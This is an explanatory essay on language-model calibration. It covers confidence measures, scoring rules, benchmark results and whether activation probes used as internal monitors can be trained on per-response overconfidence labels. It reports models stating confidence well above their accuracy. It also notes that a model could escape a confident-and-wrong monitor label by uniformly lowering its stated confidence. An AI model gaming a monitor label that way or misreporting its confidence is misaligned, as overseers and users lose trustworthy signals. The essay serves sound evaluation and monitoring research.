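# Can a single response be overconfident? Calibration, scoring rules and the labels used to train internal monitors

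## What calibration measures and how monitors are trained

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from meteorology. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group. If it rains after about 80% of the forecasts that gave an 80% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Statisticians later applied the same test to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and researchers now apply it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

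Language models can give wrong answers with great confidence, and a user who cannot check an answer has little else to judge it by. Developers would like a monitor that flags these answers. One way to build it is to collect many responses, label each as overconfident or not, and train a small detector on the labels. A response here is one answer to one question, together with any confidence the model states. It is unclear whether a single response can properly be labeled overconfident, because calibration compares confidence with results over many answers.

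### What counts as a model's confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three quantities. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for its confidence, either a probability such as 0.9 or a yes or no to whether the answer is right.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root of that is 0.71. This score measures how likely the wording is, which is not quite the same as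 how likely the answer is to be true. It also depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and replaced a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer, the mean token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

The third quantity is agreement among resampled answers. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a researcher can ask the same question ten times. If nine of the ten answers match, the confidence is 0.9. Agreement can mislead when a model repeats the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions and found that all three extra samples matched the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are small, but they show that this can happen.

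*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of estimating confidence. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement and four use stated confidence. Sixteen need access to the model's internals, which most outside users of commercial models lack, so studies of those models tend to rely on stated confidence.

### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three probabilities each time. The figures are invented.

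| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The last column follows a simple formula. For any confidence level c,

gap(c) = c − (share right among the answers stated at c).

Perfect calibration means a gap of zero at every level. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, call a model overconfident at a level above one half if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative. Their example is the bottom row of the table, a prediction of 0.9 that comes true 80% of the time. The restriction to levels above one half suits a choice between two options, where a probability of 0.3 for one option is a confidence of 0.7 in the other. With four options, a model's top answer may warrant a confidence of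 only 0.25, and researchers use the same sign rule. Many also report one gap for a whole test, the mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, which in the table is 0.81 − 0.74, or +0.07.

Chance affects all of these figures. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, point out that even perfectly calibrated forecasts will miss their target by a little in any finite sample, so the test is whether the miss is larger than chance would produce. A model whose 0.9 answers each had a true 90% chance of being right would get 40 or fewer out of 50 right only about 2.5% of the time. The same 80% accuracy on ten answers would be little evidence of overconfidence, since such a model gets eight or fewer right about 26% of the time.

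### Scores for a whole set of answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It takes the size of each gap, ignores the sign, and weights it by the share of answers in that group:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09.

This ECE is larger than the overall gap of 0.07 because, in the overall gap, underconfidence at 0.6 cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Real models state many different probabilities, so the analyst has to group them into ranges, or bins, and the result depends on the bins chosen. With all 100 answers in one bin, the same model's ECE falls to 0.07. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that an analyst can distort the result through this choice, on purpose or by accident. ECE also doesn't measure how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 0.74 every time would have an ECE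 of zero here, but its stated probabilities wouldn't help its user find the 26 errors.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer stated at 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. The average score over the table is 0.197. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real probability.

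AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Here, right answers are the positive cases and stated confidence is the score. The table has 74 right and 26 wrong answers, which make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 787 pairs and ties in 680, so the AUROC is (787 + 340) / 1,924, or 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the model halved every probability it stated, the AUROC would stay at 0.59, but the ECE would rise to 0.335. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples.

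*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ECE and the Brier score both reward accuracy, so comparisons between models need caution. For example, if one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the first has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17, and the second has 0.30 and 0.33, even though both state 0.9 confidence on every question.

### How current models do

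ConfidenceBench, a test published in July 2026, uses the Brier score as its main measure. For the test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Confidence Bench*) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they could not be in any model's training data. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, a quarter require exact calculation, a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and a quarter ask for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models, all at or near the frontier when the work began, answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is a natural baseline.

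| | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.086 | 82.7% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 0.053 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 0.067 | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.096 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.198 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.344 | 55.3% |

Five of the fifteen models did worse than the baseline, so by this measure honest guessing would have served their users better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high, so accuracy does not fully explain the differences in calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The human row deserves less weight than the others because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

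Calibration depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six question sets, after registering their analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 71% confidence and got 45% right on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but stated 83% and got 99% right on reading questions from a college admission test. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence changing less than accuracy as difficulty changes.

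Because those two sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a third in which little besides difficulty varies. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die and states a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from actuarial tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The five models trained to reason at length before answering were nearly calibrated on this set as a whole, perhaps partly because some of them recalled figures from the tables. A screening found clear signs of such recall in more than 70% of the answers from two of the five, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

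Newer models have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident when telling AI-made portraits from photographs, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested a month later, had a gap of 0.1 points. But in the question-answering audit of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Its Ultra version did far worse on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it pick 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10%. Some of that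 gap comes from the selection, since choosing problems for their high estimates favors estimates that are too high.

Whether models from late 2026 are overconfident or underconfident differs by developer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports the confidence models stated when naming who wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 stated 14.9% on average and was right 16.9% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon stated 23.0% and was right 16.7% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% and was right 5% of the time.

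### Activations and probes

All these results describe a model's performance on a test, but a user wants to know about the particular answer they received. To assess single answers, developers have turned to the model's internal activations. A language model is a stack of layers. For every token the model reads or writes, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations encode what the model has computed about the text so far, in a form that people cannot read directly.

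A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property of a text from a language model's activations, the list of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the list held only the two numbers 0.5 and −1.2, with weights 2 and 1 and a constant of zero, the sum would be −0.2 and the score 0.45. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. To find the weights, the developer runs many example texts through the model, stores the activations and labels each example 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts the weights, leaving the language model unchanged, to bring the scores as close to the labels as possible.

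Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost, whereas a probe uses numbers the first model has already computed. Their best probes recognised requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that probes are cheap to retrain when the underlying model changes. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that each new model normally needs new labelled prompts, activations and fitting. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar input. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short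 texts did poorly on long ones.

Probes are also useful for judging confidence because they do not depend on what the model writes about itself. A model that states a confidence of 98 on nearly every question gives its user almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, but its activations may still differ between the two. The linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predict success before the model has written any of its answer, and those in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) predict, partway through a solution to a mathematics problem, whether it will end up correct.

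In each of these cases the developer can label every example individually, by whether a request seeks help with an attack or whether a solution is correct. The gap formula, however, defines overconfidence for a group of answers. Of the fifty answers that the invented model stated at 0.9, forty were right and ten were wrong, so the group has a gap of 0.10. The definition doesn't identify which of the fifty were overconfident, and Silva Filho and colleagues state that nobody can judge the calibration of a single forecast. A probe's training data still needs a 1 or a 0 for each answer. The simplest solution is the confident-and-wrong label, which assigns 1 to the ten errors and 0 to the rest. It is unclear whether that label marks overconfidence or only error.

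## Decide what the confidence is compared with

A response is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the figure it is compared with. The gap formula uses the share of answers that are right, which only a set of answers can have. The confidence of a single response can be compared with other figures, and the same response can be overconfident relative to one but not another.

Psychologists have also used "overconfidence" in more than one sense. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking yourself above others. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true values of quantities such as the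 length of the Nile, they are right less than half the time.

A response that doesn't compare the model with other models can't show overplacement. Moore and Healy point out that the other two senses, overestimation and overprecision, coincide when people rate their confidence in one item at a time. Someone who is too sure they answered an item correctly overestimates their result and is also too certain of what they know. For a single response, then, overconfidence means being too sure that the answer is right, but this definition doesn't specify how sure the model should have been.

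### One response under five standards

Suppose a user asks a model whether Seattle or San Jose has more people within its city limits. The question comes from Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), a philosophy paper about calibration tests. The model answers "Seattle" and states 90% confidence, but San Jose has more people. Suppose also that this is one of 1,000 answers the model has given at 90% confidence, and that 900 of them are right. Two hundred of the 1,000 answers compare the populations of two cities, and 140 of those 200 are right.

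The simplest comparison is with the outcome, and it can be made for a single response. The Seattle answer is wrong, so its gap is 0.90 − 0, or +0.90. If the model had said San Jose with the same confidence, the gap would have been 0.90 − 1, or −0.10. By this standard, every wrong answer stated above 0% is overconfident and every right answer stated below 100% is underconfident. The confident-and-wrong label adds a threshold, so a wrong answer stated at 55% might not get it.

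The gap formula compares confidence with the success rate of a group. *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), an early review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, makes the same comparison. The model stated a confidence of 0.90 and got a share of 0.90 right across the 1,000 answers, so the gap for that group is zero. The Seattle answer is also one of the 200 city comparisons, where the share right is 0.70 and the gap is +0.20.

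A single response does have a success probability, which is the chance that it is right given specified information about it. This probability changes with the information. If all you know is that the model stated 90%, the Seattle answer has a success probability of 0.90. If you also know that the question compares two cities, it is 0.70. If you know which city is larger, it is 0, so the outcome standard is the extreme case in which the information includes the correct answer. A label of this kind is incomplete without a statement of the information used, and every response that fits the same description gets the same figure. In practice, you get the figure by counting how many of the answers that fit the description are right, and a more detailed description leaves fewer answers to count.

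Rational credence is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. For a language model, we have to decide what counts as evidence. Seattle has a larger metropolitan area than San Jose, and text that mentions this gives some support to the wrong answer that Seattle is the larger city, perhaps enough for a credence of 0.75. But if the evidence includes every population table in the training data, it supports San Jose almost conclusively, and 90% for Seattle was far too high. We can apply this standard to a single response only if the evidence determines a specific credence for that response.

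The last candidate is the model's own internal confidence. Suppose the model's token probability for "Seattle" was 0.60. Its stated confidence was then 0.30 higher than its internal confidence, and a researcher could establish this without knowing which city is larger. A researcher could also apply this standard to a single response, although token probabilities and agreement among samples can give different figures for internal confidence. A model could meet the standard and still be badly wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a similar distinction by Winkler and Murphy, who said a probability can be good because it expresses the forecaster's true belief and obeys the rules of probability, or because it reflects a lot of knowledge about the subject.

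| Standard | Figure to compare with 0.90 | Gap | Does it apply to one response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | +0.90 | Yes |
| Group success rate | 0.90 | 0 | No, only to the group |
| Success probability, given that the question compares cities | 0.70 | +0.20 | Yes, once the label names the information |
| Rational credence | 0.75 | +0.15 | Yes, if the evidence settles a figure |
| Internal confidence | 0.60 | +0.30 | Yes |

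Which standard to use depends on what the label is for. A developer who wants to warn users about errors needs to compare confidence with outcomes. Correcting the stated numbers requires success probabilities, because the corrected number should be the chance that the answer is right given what the developer can observe. Checking whether a model exaggerates requires its internal confidence, and checking whether it drew too strong a conclusion from its evidence requires rational credence. These standards aren't interchangeable. Dorst notes that some psychologists have used objective probabilities, or people's true rather than reported confidence, and argues that neither can replace rational confidence.

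### The outcome standard and a calibrated model

At any one confidence level above the threshold, the share of answers with the confident-and-wrong label is the error rate, whether or not the model is overconfident. The model in the example stated 90% confidence on 1,000 answers and got 100 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level, yet the label marks those 100 answers as overconfident. If it had got only 50 wrong, it would have been underconfident, and the label would still have marked those 50. If it had got 300 wrong, the label would have marked all 300, although a calibrated model would have made 100 errors too. Only 200 of the 300 errors would then be surplus, and the outcomes alone wouldn't show which ones.

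A model can also avoid the label by making its confidence less accurate. Suppose the developer applies the label to wrong answers stated at 85% or more. The model could state 80% on all 1,000 answers and never receive the label. Its gap would go from 0 to −0.10, and its average Brier score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.10. To avoid the label without making its confidence less accurate, the model would have to lower its confidence specifically on the wrong answers, which requires information that distinguishes them from the 900 correct ones.

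The choice of standard changes which responses are labeled overconfident, as well as how many. If the standard is the success probability for the type of question, all 200 city comparisons are overconfident by 0.20, including the 140 that are right. The other 800 answers have a success probability of 760/800, or 0.95, so none of them is overconfident, although 40 are wrong. Only the 60 wrong city comparisons are overconfident under both standards.

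Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out in 1976 that if someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it turns out to be false, that alone does not discredit the 0.7. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the probabilities.

Dorst makes the objection more general. A person whose opinions are always rational will still get some answers wrong on a test. Because the person had some confidence in those answers, they will look overconfident on them, and they will look underconfident on the answers they got right. Dorst concludes that we should always expect apparent overconfidence when we select answers because people tended to get them wrong. The confident-and-wrong label selects such answers, and its threshold widens the gap between confidence and accuracy by keeping only the high-confidence errors. A large gap among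 the labeled responses is therefore no evidence of a fault, since a perfectly rational forecaster would show one too.

The label can still be useful. A confident error misleads the reader even if 90% confidence was reasonable, and developers can often check whether an answer was right but not how confident it was rational to be. "Confident error" is a more accurate name for the label than "overconfident", because a wrong answer does not by itself show that the confidence was unreasonable.

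### When the share of right answers is a guide to rational confidence

If single outcomes cannot show that confidence was irrational, it is fair to ask how a whole test can. Dorst's answer uses three quantities, each an average over a set of answers, such as all those a person gave at 80%:

- C is the person's actual credence, or degree of confidence.
- R is the credence that would be rational given the person's evidence.
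- T is the proportion of the answers that are true.

The person is overconfident if C is greater than R. Psychologists cannot observe R, so they measure T, and if C is well above T, they infer that C is above R. This inference works only if T is a good guide to R. None of the studies that Dorst cites represents R as a separate quantity, so none states the assumptions that would justify the inference.

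T is sometimes a bad guide to whether you are overconfident. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and you give heads a 60% chance on each of 100 tosses. The coin lands heads 30 times. C and R are both 0.6 and T is 0.3, but you were unlucky, not overconfident. In another of Dorst's cases, Georgie is wrong about most of geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. A language model with old training data is in a similar position when a user asks about the present, although it could make some allowance for the date.

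Dorst argues that T is a good guide to R under two conditions, Deference and Independence. Deference means that if you learned what confidence was rational for the test-taker, you would adopt it yourself, much as you adopt a weather forecaster's 80% chance of rain. In symbols, for every answer in the set,

P(the answer is right | R = x) = x,

where P is your own probability before you see the results. The justification is that the test-taker knows everything you know about the test and also knows the particular questions, so their evidence is better than yours. Independence means that once you know R, learning that some of the answers were right or wrong would not change your confidence in the rest.

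In an imaginary case, somebody long ago tossed many biased coins and recorded each coin's markings on one side of a tablet and the result of the toss on the other. Bianca says she can read a coin's bias from its markings. Nobody else can read them, but you can still test her by showing her the markings and counting how often her predictions come true. If she is right on 79% of the predictions she makes with 80% confidence, that is evidence that she can read the coins, whereas 60% would be evidence that she can't. On an ordinary test, the rational credence corresponds to the coin's bias.

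Suppose a person gives 50 answers at 80% and gets 35 right, which is 70%. Under Deference and Independence, the answers behave like tosses of a coin with bias R, so this result is about four times as likely if R is 0.7 as if R is 0.8:

(0.7/0.8)³⁵ × (0.3/0.2)¹⁵ ≈ 4.1.

Dorst starts with every value of R from 0.60 to 0.99 equally likely and counts any value below 0.75 as substantial overconfidence. The result raises the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5% to 78%.

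Independence fails when the answers tend to be right or wrong together. In Dorst's example, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. A 60% confidence in heads is rational for each toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will. In a related result, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a consistent forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Models usually take tests without feedback too, and one gap in the training data can produce many related errors.

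Deference fails when you know something relevant that the test-taker did not. Someone who knows the Seattle answer is wrong gives it a probability of 0, whatever R is. A developer who sorts responses by outcome before asking whether the wrong ones were overconfident also knows the answers are wrong. Sorting them this way removes the connection between T and R that made the test informative.

Knowing the overall score has a weaker effect of the same kind. If the score is surprisingly low, part of the reason is probably bad luck or misleading questions, which the test-taker could not have allowed for. Dorst simulates a Bianca who judges every coin's bias correctly, with the biases spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Her average confidence was 72.7% in the rounds where 60% of her predictions came true, and 77% in the rounds where 90% did. She looks overconfident on hard tests and underconfident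 on easy ones, even though she never misjudges a coin. In the earlier example of 50 answers, if information of this sort means you should expect the percentage of right answers to be ten points lower than R suggests, the 70% result lowers the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5% to 22%.

Moore and Healy had derived a similar effect for people who estimate their score on a whole quiz. A student might expect 5 out of 10 beforehand and come away with the impression of having got 2. If the student has reason to weight the two figures equally, the best estimate is 3.5. When such impressions are accurate on average, students like this one will overestimate their scores on hard quizzes even though they use their information correctly.

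Dorst also had 200 Americans each compare 20 random pairs drawn from the country's 20 largest cities. On the questions that most people found hard, average confidence was 75.1% and 45.2% of answers were right. On the easy ones, average confidence was 84.7% and 92.1% of answers were right. A simulation of perfectly rational people showed a milder form of the same pattern, so Dorst infers that real people fell short of perfect rationality, but by less than the raw gaps suggest. Adding random errors to the simulated people's confidence brought the results closer to the data, though the simulation still almost never produced scores as low as the real ones. A version in which some people's evidence was more misleading than others' also fitted well, but Dorst recognised that it suited the test only after seeing the results. The experiment therefore shows that rational people could produce much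 of the hard-easy effect, but not how much of it they do produce. The same caution applies to the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in language models. It applies less to their test on age at death, which does not rely on counting right and wrong answers.

Even where both conditions hold, the argument is about the average of R. Deference gives every answer in the set the same probability only because you know nothing that distinguishes one from another. In a footnote, Dorst grants a referee's point that the average rational credence in a set might be determinate while the rational credence in each member is not. Suppose a model is asked whether Seattle or San Jose is larger. It answers "Seattle" at 90% and later, with the same evidence, answers "San Jose" at 90%. One of the two cities is larger, so the rational credences must add up to 1 and average 0.50, whatever the evidence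 is. The two responses are therefore overconfident by 0.40 on average. How that excess divides between them depends on the evidence, and if the evidence doesn't settle it, neither response has a definite gap of its own.

Two people might also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In that case, 80% could be rational for the test-taker without being rational for you, and Deference could fail. Dorst leaves open whether calibration tests could then show anything about rationality. The problem is at least as serious for models, because researchers would have to agree on what a model's evidence is before they could ask what it supports.

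### The dispute over single events

Some psychologists have doubted that a mismatch between confidence and results is an error. Overconfidence became one of the best-known biases in the research that followed Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's influential work on human judgment in the 1970s and 1980s. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that people do not violate probability theory, on either of two leading views of probability, when their confidence in a single answer differs from their long-run rate of right answers.

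Frequentists define probability as a rate over many repeated events. Gigerenzer quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who held that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, comparing confidence in one answer with a long-run rate compares two different things. Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti define probability as a degree of belief, which can apply to a single event. They require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, so no outcome can show that a consistent belief was wrong.

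Gigerenzer supported this with two experiments, run with Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting. People answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. In the first experiment, with 80 people, average confidence in single answers was 0.67 and the share right was 0.52, which is the usual gap. But they estimated that they had got 0.52 right, and the true share on those occasions was 0.53. In the second experiment, with 97 people, confidence in single answers was 0.16 too high on average, while the estimates were 0.04 too low.

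These results fit the frequentist view better than the subjectivist one. If confidence in each answer is a probability, the expected share of right answers is the average of those probabilities, so someone whose confidence averages 0.67 should expect to get about 67% right. People who average 0.67 but estimate that they got 52% right are inconsistent by de Finetti's test, unless working through the questions taught them something they had not used in their ratings. A developer can run the same check on a model without knowing the correct answers, by comparing its average stated confidence with its estimate of the share it got right.

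In a 1996 reply that Dorst quotes, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated" and described the disagreement as one about norms. They gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident he will recover completely, but is right only 75% of the time when she says this. The patient would have reason to be upset. They also argued that estimates of frequency can be badly biased too.

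Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that Kahneman and Tversky were entitled to hold their philosophy of probability but not to impose it on the people in their experiments. Gigerenzer aimed to explain when estimates of frequency are accurate, and had not claimed that they always are.

The philosopher Peter Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found that the two sides had partly misunderstood each other. He reports that Kahneman and Tversky thought Gigerenzer denied that there are any standards for judgments about single events, when Gigerenzer's actual complaint was that psychologists had assumed such standards without defending them. Vranas also objects to the question Gigerenzer asked in 1991, because calibration studies compare a long-run rate with a level of confidence that many judgments share, not with confidence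 in one event. In the surgeon's case, that comparison clearly matters. Gigerenzer replied that a few reasonable examples cannot establish a general rule, and Vranas concedes that surgeons' forecasts are unlike the questions in these experiments.

Vranas has the stronger argument, but it does not support the confident-and-wrong label. The surgeon is at fault because she is wrong too often when she says 99%, and one patient who failed to recover would not establish that. Neither side of the dispute holds that a single wrong answer proves a 90% confidence mistaken. Frequentists hold that the 90% has no meaning for a single event, subjectivists require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, and Kahneman and Tversky judged confidence by results over many answers.

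*Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (Gigerenzer, 2001) argues that the way researchers choose questions can make people look overconfident. For example, New York is further south than Rome, which surprises people who judge by temperature, because Rome is warmer. If experimenters favor questions like this, people will make more errors than their knowledge would lead them to expect. Gigerenzer cites a review of 130 studies by Peter Juslin and colleagues, in which overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that had sampled their questions at random. Random sampling does not always remove overconfidence, however. On Dorst's randomly sampled city pairs, people averaged 79.8% confidence but got 68.0% right. Still, a developer who chooses test questions because earlier models failed on them is making the kind of selection Gigerenzer describes, and should expect the next model to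 look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions.

Gigerenzer also objects that the probability of a single event leaves its reference class unstated, meaning the set of cases the percentage refers to. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. A model's 90% for Seattle is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to repeated answers to this one question, to comparisons of cities, or to everything the model states at 90%. A subjectivist can reply that a degree of belief needs no reference class, but checking the 90% against a count of right answers requires choosing one.

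## Work out what one right or wrong answer can show

Checking confidence against a count of right answers requires a group of answers, and somebody has to choose the group. A scoring rule can grade a single forecast without one. The Seattle answer, stated at 90% and wrong, has a Brier score of 0.81 whatever group it belongs to. But that score can reflect overconfidence, bad luck or both, and one outcome is not enough to separate them, so developers can't use the score to label a single response as overconfident.

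### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always gives them a worse expected score. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the general idea back to at least 1952.

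Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so for an answer stated at 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%, and so does better by exaggerating.

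The Brier score squares the distance, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Take one response with confidence c and success probability p. It scores (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong, so

expected Brier score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= c² − 2pc + p
= (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't contain c, so the forecaster can't change it by stating a different number. The first term is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the forecaster states p, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

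The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope of this expression with respect to c is (c − p) / (c(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the minimum is again at c = p. The two rules differ most near certainty. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 2.30 at 90% confidence, 4.61 at 99% and infinite at 100%, while the Brier score at those levels is only 0.81, 0.98 and 1.

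### Miscalibration and luck in one score

In the expected Brier score, only the term (c − p)² measures miscalibration. The other term, p(1 − p), remains even when the stated confidence c equals p, because the outcome is uncertain. It is largest when the answer has an even chance of being right.

Which share of the penalty counts as miscalibration depends on p, and p depends on the information specified. These are the figures for the Seattle answer, with c = 0.9:

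| Information specified | p | (c − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model stated 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Also, the question compares two cities | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Also, San Jose is larger | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The response the user sees scores either 0.01 or 0.81, never 0.09 or 0.25, and both scores are possible in each of the first two rows. If p is 0.9, the confidence was correct and the wrong answer was bad luck. If p is 0.7, the confidence was 0.2 too high, but a wrong answer was still less likely than a right one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) defines calibration error using only the information in the first row, the model's stated probability.

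Even the expected score does not measure overconfidence. A model that states 0.5 when its chance of being right is 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and one that states 0.9 when its chance is 0.7 is overconfident, yet both have an expected score of 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery give a related warning that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations, since some situations are harder to predict than others.

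No formula can estimate the miscalibration, (c − p)², from one outcome and be correct on average for every p. Any such formula must assign some number u to a right answer and some number v to a wrong one, so its expected value is pu + (1 − p)v. That is a straight line in p, while (c − p)² is a curve. Two independent answers with the same p would be enough. If their outcomes are Y₁ and Y₂, the product (c − Y₁)(c − Y₂) has an expected value of exactly (c − p)². The estimate would be very rough, since at 90% confidence the product can only be 0.01, −0.09 or 0.81.

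The signed gap, c − p, is easier to estimate because it is the expected value of c − Y, the difference between confidence and a single outcome. For the city comparisons, 70% of answers have a difference of −0.10 and 30% have a difference of +0.90, which averages to the true gap of +0.20. But no single answer has a difference near +0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.46, more than twice the overconfidence being measured. The strongest argument for using single outcomes as training data is that they can give the right answer when averaged over many similar responses, even if they are uninformative about each one.

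### Calibration and discrimination

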